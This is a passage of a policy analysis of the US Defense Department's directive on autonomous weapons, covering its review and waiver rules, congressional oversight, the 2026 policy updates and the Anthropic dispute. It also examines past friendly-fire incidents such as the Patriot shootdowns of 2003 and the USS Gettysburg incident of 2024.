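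Officials stopped giving even this much information after the new text appeared. At a briefing on 30 January 2023, they told groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that they couldn't comment on specific weapons. Horowitz gave DefenseScoop the same answer that summer, and a spokesperson repeated it in September. When DefenseScoop asked whether this was official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason.

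In August 2023 an unnamed official, a senior expert on autonomy and AI, told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" and that the Department was putting the rigor of the new directive into practice, but suggested that the details were classified. This may mean that at least one weapon was under review, or only that the Department had set up the review process.

Little information has become public since. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. Its primer describes the review in detail but mentions no weapon that has completed one. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported in June that the Department was still "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the process had covered.

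The same month, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Department's AI technologies don't autonomously select or strike targets, NDTV reported. That statement came closest to describing current practice, but it doesn't rule out weapons in development, or autonomous weapons that don't use AI, like the example munition. Congress now requires annual reports on approvals, so some members of Congress may know much more than the public.

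There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of a review secret, because an enemy who learned exactly how a munition recognizes a radar could build a better decoy. That reason doesn't apply to the number of weapons the Department has reviewed, approved and refused. In 2019, the Department effectively disclosed that it had reviewed none.

### Whether the review restrains or eases development

Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, argued that the 2023 changes make autonomous weapons easier to approve. He told Breaking Defense that the text may look daunting but is meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who now know which criteria they must meet. In an article, he described the revised directive as a road map for passing the review.

 

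Klare's textual evidence is that the phrase "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the 2023 text and never in the original. His count is right, and Scharre agrees that the phrase is softer than the old promise to "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated. But the phrase never appears in the section on senior review, and four of the six uses concern monitoring a weapon to see whether it needs more testing. Also, no affordable number of trials could have fulfilled the old promise.

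Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected more broadly that the directive "facilitates US development of autonomous weapons systems" and is not a policy of self-restraint. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the Department with taking its policies and processes seriously but called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

Scharre and Horowitz describe the same changes as fixes to the review process. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2012 text required a review but didn't explain how to get one or whom to ask. The new text names an office to receive requests, and he sees it as supplying the procedures for carrying out the reviews. Horowitz presented the revision as a clarification. Both men have a stake in the directive, since each led work on one of its two versions, but the 2012 text did lack these instructions.

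The two views are compatible, because a clear procedure can lead to both more autonomous weapons and more scrutiny of them. An engineer who avoided autonomy because he thought the policy banned it may now propose an autonomous weapon. A program that would once have gone ahead without anyone considering a review now has to document why it doesn't need one. The officials who conduct the review also have more points to verify than they did in 2012, so the test is somewhat harder on paper.

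The officials' decisions aren't published, so nobody outside the government can tell how hard the test is in practice. Klare's green light would be a poor description if the officials had sent back a third of the weapons they saw, or required a recall link on most of them. It would be a good one if they had approved every weapon without changes, unless the services had already fixed the problems on the working group's advice. Outsiders also can't tell how much human judgment the officials consider "appropriate" for a weapon that can't be recalled, or how large a change they consider substantial.

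## Who can waive, change or enforce the directive

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. Paragraph 4.2 of the 2023 text allows this "in cases of urgent military need" if any of four officials asks for it: the Under Secretary for Policy, either of the two under secretaries who take turns on the review, or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive doesn't define an urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require the officials to review the weapon once the emergency is over.

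### What a waiver leaves in force

A waiver can cover only Section 4, which contains the two lists of points to verify, and paragraph 1.2.c, which requires the approvals. The rest of the directive still applies:

| Requirement | Can the Deputy Secretary waive it under paragraph 4.2? |
|---|---|
| Approval by three senior officials, before formal development and before fielding | Yes |
| A check that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Yes, because only Section 4 requires it |
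| A demonstration that people can quickly reprogram the weapon | Yes, except for weapons that use AI, which Section 3 also covers |
| Design for appropriate human judgment | No |
| Limits on time and area | No |
| Realistic testing, and monitoring after fielding | No |
| Legal review | No, but the senior officials no longer have to verify it |
| Use consistent with the weapon's design, testing and training | No |

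The 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 text has no such exception, but paragraph 2.9.c separately requires the services to have lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, and a waiver doesn't apply to that requirement. The 2012 wording was clearer, though the practical difference is probably small.

The 2012 text also joined the officials who could request a waiver with "and", which a careful lawyer might have read as requiring all three to agree. The 2023 text uses "or", so one official who thinks a weapon is urgent can now ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver even if the other reviewers would have rejected the weapon.

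Suppose a war begins, enemy air defenses are shooting down American aircraft, and the Army has 200 of the radar-hunting munitions in a test program. The fielding review would take two months. Pilots could die during that wait, which is a good reason to have a waiver.

The Army must still test the munition realistically if the review is waived. But Section 3 sets no pass mark, so the Army would decide whether the results were good enough, unless the Pentagon's operational test director oversees the program. Nobody outside the Army would have to check what happens when a friendly radar matches the library. The waiver, used when commanders are in the greatest hurry, therefore removes the only step that expressly requires anyone to look at a weapon's engagement logic.

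Because a waiver isn't an approval, the Army couldn't rely on it for a later version of the munition, as it could with an earlier senior review. The next model would need either a review or another waiver.

### How the directive can change, and what Congress must hear

The Secretary or Deputy Secretary can sign a new version of the directive that removes even the requirements paragraph 4.2 leaves in force. Congress doesn't vote on changes or waivers, but it has passed three provisions that require the Department to report to the defense committees. The provisions, which the Congressional Research Service lists in its primer on the policy, are all in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending.

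| Provision | What the Secretary must send the committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, NDAA for fiscal 2024 | A description of any change to the directive, with the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| Section 1066, NDAA for fiscal 2025 | A comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
| Section 1061, NDAA for fiscal 2026 | Notice of any waiver | Within 30 days |

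AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an online copy of the waiver provision, lists what each notice of a waiver must include: the rationale, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver is likely to last. The notice must be unclassified, but the Secretary may add a classified annex.

Section 1061 also put the waiver rule into the permanent military code, as section 130g of title 10, and made it apply to "any successor directive", so the Department can't avoid the rule by replacing the directive. Section 1061 added legal reviews to the annual report as well.

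These rules make it harder to change the directive or waive the review quietly, and having to explain a waiver in writing may deter officials from requesting one. But the notice can come afterward. If the Deputy Secretary waived the review on the first day of a war and the Army fired the munitions on the second, the Department could lawfully tell Congress four weeks later. None of the three provisions requires the Department to publish anything.

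### Who can enforce it

The directive sets no penalty for ignoring it and gives nobody outside the Department a right to complain that a weapon breaks its rules. The Department enforces it through ordinary management. The three reviewers can withhold approval, the Under Secretary for Policy oversees policy on these weapons, and combatant commanders must use them in line with the directive.

The 2012 text made one under secretary responsible for the "establishment and enforcement" of standards for testing, safety and reliability. The 2023 text makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of such standards but doesn't mention enforcing them. That official must also oversee and evaluate developmental testing, which may amount to nearly the same thing as enforcement. It would still be better if one named official had a duty to stop any program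 that broke the rules.

Congress has stronger tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) suggests that Congress could write the directive's requirements into law, require more notices, or restrict funding for developing or using autonomous weapons. A military service can ignore an internal rule for a while, but it would find it much harder to build a weapon without funding.

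### The update due in September 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The White House said the reviews are yearly because AI is developing fast. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and must be consistent with the administration's wider AI policy.

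Parts of that policy could pull the update in different directions. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official in a hurry might regard the senior review as one. But they must also test AI rigorously and ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines all four words. The table applies them to a version of the example weapon that uses AI to recognize radars:

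| Term | Meaning in NSPM-11 | What it could require of the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It attacks radars in its library, and only those, on mission after mission |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside its intended operating conditions | It still tells radars apart in weather or jamming that its designers didn't plan for |
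| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives | Engineers can make it abandon doubtful matches |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes, and take corrective action as needed | Someone can see what it is doing and correct it |

Two of these definitions could make the directive stricter. Under the 2023 text, testers check an AI's robustness against its design requirements, but NSPM-11's definition of robustness also covers conditions the designers did not intend.

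Controllability is harder to show for the munition because nobody can monitor it or call it off after launch. The Army could argue that correcting the software between missions is enough, but that argument is weaker when the munition is already approaching a friendly ship.

The word is also a little surprising, since the Department removed several references to "control" from the directive in 2023 and US diplomats have resisted it as a general standard. The memorandum never mentions "human judgment", the directive's central phrase. The update may still keep that phrase, but the memorandum doesn't expressly require it.

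The directive doesn't define AI, while NSPM-11 uses a definition from a federal statute. Adopting the same definition in the directive would help developers know whether its extra rules for AI apply to a munition with a stored library.

The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version of the directive. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and web and news searches on 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, didn't find it. The searches weren't exhaustive, and the Department could have issued an update without releasing it.

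NSPM-11 sets no consequence for missing the deadline and states that nobody can enforce it against the government in court. If the Department has issued an update privately, Section 251 requires it to tell the defense committees, so they may know before the public does.

### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the President signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update. Gallego (2026) asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. The first was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops, whether from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or AI that recommends targets.

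Gallego's question also covers AI that recommends targets, which the directive generally doesn't. The Department could therefore write excellent rules for weapons and still leave part of the question unanswered. If an officer fires on a friendly vehicle because a program gave a bad recommendation, the people inside are in as much danger as if an autonomous weapon had made the mistake.

Gallego also asked whether adversaries might cause such accidents deliberately. The United States depends on other countries for bases and permission to fly over their territory. He argued that if an enemy tricked an American weapon into killing civilians in a host country, that country might restrict or withdraw its permission. This gives the enemy a reason to look for errors in a weapon even when exploiting them wouldn't help on the battlefield.

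His other questions covered:

- how the Department balances fast adoption against this kind of manipulation
- what protects civilians in host countries
- whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory
- who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm from these weapons, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff for that work

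Gallego had not heard back when he spoke to reporters the following week, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. His deadline had not yet passed, so this doesn't show that Hegseth refused to answer.

Michael Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 text, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. His trust is reasonable to a point, because commanders don't want weapons that attack their own troops. But wanting reliable weapons doesn't help much with errors that the military hasn't noticed, and a hurried update could leave less time to notice them. Horowitz also thought that Congress could make a difference by putting into law the human role in decisions about force.

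### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its version of the NDAA for fiscal 2027, which it finished drafting on 10 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language, which largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill is open to autonomous weapons and urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

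The bill would write the senior review and the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also make that standard more specific. According to Liang, covered systems would need to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- give their controllers enough data to monitor them
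- keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets

The example weapon would have trouble meeting most of the requirements on this list, because nobody supervises or controls it after launch and only its timer can end the mission early. Depending on how the final text treats munitions, the bill could require the Army to add a radio link or give up the design.

The requirement to keep records could help even when nobody can intervene. If, before diving, the munition transmitted the signal it had detected and the library entry it had matched, investigators could learn why it attacked a friendly ship. The bill would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because investigators could find the same bad rule from a munition that turned toward a friendly ship but ran out of time, without anyone being killed.

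The committee would also bar the use of AI or autonomous technology to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would ban using it to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. NOTUS noted that the bill doesn't detail what appropriate human judgment would look like. Other senators introduced bills in the same weeks, including Adam Schiff, who proposed separate design and safety requirements in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026).

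The main advantage of a law is that the Deputy Secretary couldn't change or waive it, except where Congress allowed. The main disadvantage is that a law is slow to correct. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months. Congress could reduce this problem by putting broad duties such as testing and review into law, and leaving technical details like the state transition matrix to the directive.

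The House bill would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave it much more freedom to decide how to resolve them. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July.

The Senate hasn't passed its version. A vote to begin debate on it failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favor, 46 against and 60 votes needed. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing dated 17 November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise that Congress might take up before the end of the year. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if they don't become law.

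Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so a new attempt might well look more like the Senate committee's text. Reed, who wrote much of the language with Coons, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The senators were partly responding to a dispute over who decides whether an AI model is ready for use in autonomous weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later reportedly asked them to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy that would require vendors to accept "any lawful use", according to Liang.

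Anthropic refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged these orders in two courts on 9 March. A district court in California temporarily blocked them on 26 March, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service described the appeals court's decision as undoing the district court's in an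 account updated on 21 April.

In June a Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each attack. The claim is wrong in that sense, because the directive doesn't require such approval, but the official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon.

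In the remarks the Congressional Research Service quotes, Amodei discussed reliability and made no claim about what the directive guarantees. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because a person can be responsible for launching a weapon that isn't reliable enough to launch.

The directive does address reliability. If the Department wanted to put Claude in charge of selecting and attacking targets, it would have to test the weapon under Section 3 and, in most cases, take it through senior review. The Department could reasonably argue that these steps, rather than a company's contract, should determine whether the weapon is ready. A company may understand its model's weaknesses very well, but it doesn't know everything about the mission and isn't accountable to voters.

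Anthropic's best answer is that the Department makes its own rules and judges whether it has followed them. "Lawful" is also a weaker condition than "consistent with the directive", because the directive is an internal policy and a use could break it and still be lawful. The Department can also change or waive the directive without asking the vendor. A contract that named the 2023 text's requirements might have given Anthropic more assurance than one that allowed "all lawful purposes", without giving it a veto over individual missions.

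The argument was about a possible future use. As of April, the Department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon. The military has reportedly used Claude in operations, including against Iran, but the directive generally doesn't apply to software that only helps people choose targets.

NSPM-11 later made part of the Pentagon's position national policy. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

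### A new command and faster buying

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters meant to bring together the military's scattered work on drones. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, issued a one-page memo on 30 November with the next steps. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported these dates:

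- **by 31 December 2026:** discuss the command's proposed powers to buy equipment, and other "service-like authorities", with Congress
- **by 7 January 2027:** send the President a choice for its first permanent commander
- **by 1 October 2027:** have the command able to begin work

The command's approved mission includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems. Vincent's account of the memo doesn't mention the directive, but a one-page schedule is unlikely to list every policy that applies, so the omission isn't evidence that the command will ignore it.

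The directive already binds combatant commands, so the new command would have to follow it. But paragraph 2.9 makes only certain officials responsible for designing weapons properly, testing them, submitting them for senior review and certifying their operators. Those officials are the secretaries of the military departments, the heads of defense agencies and field activities, and the commander of Special Operations Command. The paragraph doesn't list the commander of any other combatant command.

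Any weapons the new command develops would still need the same tests and approvals, because the directive requires them regardless of who builds the weapon. But the command's commander wouldn't clearly have the duty to carry out the tests or send a weapon to the reviewers. The Department could fix this by adding the commander to the list when it updates the directive.

The question may arise before Congress acts. The project's leaders wrote that, without new legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". If he gives the command some of a service's power to buy weapons, he should state in the same order that the service's duties under paragraph 2.9 transfer with that power. Congress could also settle the question in the Senate committee's bill, which would create a similar robotics and autonomous systems command.

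Hegseth has made other changes to speed up buying. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. In November, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo intended to reform the Department's lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

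Many of those counter-drone weapons, such as a gun that defends a base while its crew can stop it, are exempt from senior review. Such a gun needs only the ordinary approvals, which Hegseth wants to speed up. Removing duplicate paperwork may get it to troops sooner with no loss of safety. Leaving less time for tests could make it less safe, because the directive's other safeguards for exempt weapons are fairly limited.

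Buying weapons faster doesn't change what the directive requires, and the required paperwork and testing still take time and trained people. According to Liang, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that checks operational testing, which has already shrunk.

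## Past unintended engagements and the kind of error behind each

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Tornado shootdown is more useful for judging the directive because investigators faulted the rule Patriot used to recognize a target, as well as equipment and training.

### The Tornado

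Two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a night mission over Iraq. Their route passed within range of a Patriot battery whose crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crew could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like Patriot's.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, gives the sequence:

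1. The pilot of the second Tornado began his descent toward the base.
2. Patriot's computer tracked the aircraft and displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.
3. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. No answer came.
4. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired.
5. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

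The crew followed their rules of engagement, and the computer worked as programmed. The programmers had based its criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The board called them "very broad" and concluded that they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, repeated the finding in a statement to Parliament.

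This was a specification error, because the computer worked as designed but the design was wrong for the job. Broad criteria were reasonable for a weapon that might be used anywhere, since a narrow rule could miss an unfamiliar missile and get a Patriot crew killed. The mistake was using them in a war where the enemy's missiles were better known and many friendly aircraft were flying.

The board listed the broad criteria as one of eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the crew didn't know about it because the cockpit didn't warn of every such failure. An encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

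The battery could also have queried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but it didn't have the codes loaded. A dead power supply might have prevented a reply to that query too. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio. They couldn't see the wider airspace, where they might have recognized that a friendly aircraft was returning.

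The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognize false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person decided to launch, but the crew had very little to check the computer's conclusion against.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news story, investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence. Both explanations can be right, because Patriot's criteria treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a fault in a friendly aircraft made it look more like a target. A tighter rule about flight paths would have made the same fault less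 dangerous.

The Ministry published only some of the board's 12 recommendations. The published ones cover the Tornado's IFF, airspace planning, and passing the findings to the Americans. They do not include tighter criteria, although British liaison officers were to follow up on what the US side did.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, American commanders wanted another check before it fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but kept the launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes this arrangement in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

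On 2 April, electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only meant them to prepare, according to Hawley, but he didn't know or didn't remember that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. According to The Register (2004), it found no ballistic missile and instead detected the F/A-18 flown by Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed him.

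The clearest problem was the interface between the crews and the machine. Switching a launcher to ready ordinarily only prepared it to fire, but in automatic mode it also launched the missile. Commanders had improvised this arrangement within ten days, during the war. Better training might have taught the tactical director to check the mode first.

The false track is harder to classify because Hawley doesn't explain whether a component failed, the code should have rejected the interference, or nobody had specified how to handle it. The interceptor's behavior may also point to a specification error, although Hawley doesn't describe its software. If the rule was to attack whatever the seeker found near the expected position, the software correctly followed a bad rule.

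An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and an obvious example of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He is not a neutral observer, because he had warned the Army about this kind of automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

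Hawley also traces the automatic mode to an earlier mistake. Patriot's designers adapted its engagement logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft, where objects are far easier to misclassify. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step. The Army then came to rely on it.

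If Hawley is right, the Army made the same mistake with the automatic mode and the missile criteria. Each made sense in one setting, and the Army used it in another without checking whether it still made sense there.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. In its published summary (Defense Science Board, 2005), the task force judged the missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths.

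Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The Army had set up Patriot to operate largely automatically and had trained its operators to trust the software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. The board considered this approach a poor match for a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, so it did not fire on more than 99.99% of the flights. But the batteries fired at only 11 targets in all, nine enemy missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of their engagements were against their own side. That rate can alarm a crew deciding whether to believe the symbol on the screen, even though the error rate per flight is tiny.

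Testers would have found it very hard to measure an error rate of one in 20,500 in advance. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, they would have needed about 61,000 flights without an error, by the rule of three (three divided by the rate).

Testing and training had warned the Army of the underlying problems, though, and it didn't act. The board reported that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley recalls that operational tests before the war had also produced some of the same kinds of incidents.

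The board counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed to be an enemy missile system. This resembles the hypothetical case of a munition attacking a friendly radar, except that people chose the target. The public summary doesn't explain why the crew misidentified the battery.

### Dhahran, where Patriot didn't fire

On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery defending the area did not engage the missile. GAO traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer kept time.

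The computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer cut the number off after 24 bits. This made each tenth of a second wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for roughly 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The Patriot system used its clock to predict where its radar should search next for the Scud. The clock was off by enough time for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre, so the radar searched the wrong area and detected nothing, and the system dropped the track.

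This was a software fault, because the code didn't calculate time as accurately as the system needed. The designers had also wrongly assumed that batteries would move often and run for only a few hours at a stretch, so nobody had planned for an error that grew over four days. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error, and corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

Under the directive's definitions, the Dhahran incident would count as a failure but not an unintended engagement, since the battery attacked nothing. Correct code would have given Patriot a chance to stop the Scud, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because in that case the computer applied its criteria as the programmers intended.

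### The Vincennes

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried an early version of Aegis and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and was climbing along its normal route.

Crew members identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward the ship. The aircraft didn't answer radio warnings. The captain authorized the engagement, and the ship fired two missiles.

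Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these reports with the data recorded on board. Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian IFF code. One operator had also reported a military code, which investigators thought he had probably picked up from another aircraft at the airport. They concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

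Wills, a former naval officer, told the American Homefront Project (2025) that people watching the display thought they were seeing an F-14 on an attack run, and said, "So what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive." Operators had to compare successive altitude figures on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, and the investigation recommended looking at a clearer way to show this.

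The Vincennes shootdown therefore happened mostly because the crew misread correct information, though the interface contributed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado instead believed a wrong classification. People made every important decision aboard the Vincennes, so requiring human approval may not prevent accidents like the Tornado's.

### The Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, local time. The Navy released its investigation a year later with many conclusions redacted. The unredacted text partly explains what went wrong.

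The Truman's aircraft had been attacking Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). But two were still approaching the carrier, and they appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and restored that coverage only shortly before the engagement. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the crew then identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The captain decided to shoot.

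The first missile destroyed the jet after both aviators had ejected. A second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another F/A-18 and fell into the sea. The ship's crew had targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's battle watch captain didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

Two systems that could have identified the jets had been unreliable for weeks. The ship's IFF failed intermittently, in several ways. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The people on watch didn't know that IFF wasn't working, according to TWZ. An early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar too.

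The Gettysburg's crew were also unused to working with the rest of the group, having done so on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. Investigators found that key members of the crew hadn't taken steps that would have prevented the shot. They concluded that the captain's decision was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and that his team couldn't help him regain his grasp of the situation.

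An unnamed Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships besides the cruiser and that contractors were correcting the software. Another said that the Navy had spent over $55 million on deficiencies in Aegis since the accident. These statements are good evidence of a software fault, though they come from a briefing. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only a lack of joint training, of forceful backup on the cruiser, and of cohesion in the group, so anyone who read only the summary would take the shootdown for a purely human error.

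Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more specific explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its findings. He wrote that IFF replies, position reports and electronic warfare messages had got stuck in the ship's software, and that nobody had told the crew of this. His sources are unnamed, so his account is weak evidence on its own, but the officials' later remarks about IFF are consistent with it.

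Eyer also wrote that the defending ships had to shoot at anything they had not positively identified as friendly. If so, the rule resembled Patriot's criteria in treating a friendly aircraft as a threat when its identification failed. That could reflect a specification error in the instructions given to people. But the published findings don't include this conclusion, and a strike group under missile attack has a reason for such a rule.

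### The causes side by side

The table below sorts the findings by kind of error. "Interface" covers controls, displays and warnings, and "training" includes the habits and procedures the crews had learned.

| Case | Hardware fault | Software fault | Specification error | Interface | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, in the aircraft's IFF | None identified | Yes, missile criteria too broad | Yes, no cockpit warning that IFF had failed | Yes, to fire early and trust the system |
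| F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear, radar interference | Unclear | Possible, in how the interceptor chose its target | Yes, "ready" also meant "fire" | Yes, over-reliance on automation |
| Dhahran, 1991 (no engagement) | None identified | Yes, clock error | Partly, designers expected short periods of use | No warning of the growing error | Not a main finding |
| Vincennes, 1988 | None identified as a cause | None identified as a cause | None identified | Partly, altitude trend hard to see | Yes, crew misread data under stress |
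| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unclear, several systems degraded | Yes, according to Navy officials | Not established | Possible, crew unaware IFF was down | Yes, poor integration and procedures |

Some causes don't fit any column. The planners who wrote the Tornado's return procedures hadn't allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries, and the battery that fired lacked communications equipment because of a shipping delay. The board also found the rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The crew killed two allies while obeying those rules, so this weakness is close to a specification error.

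Any one of several corrections could have prevented the launch against the Tornado. A working IFF would have, waiting a little longer probably would have, and tighter criteria might have. An engineer who wants to prevent the next accident can work on whichever fault is easiest to correct, but shouldn't conclude that the others were harmless.

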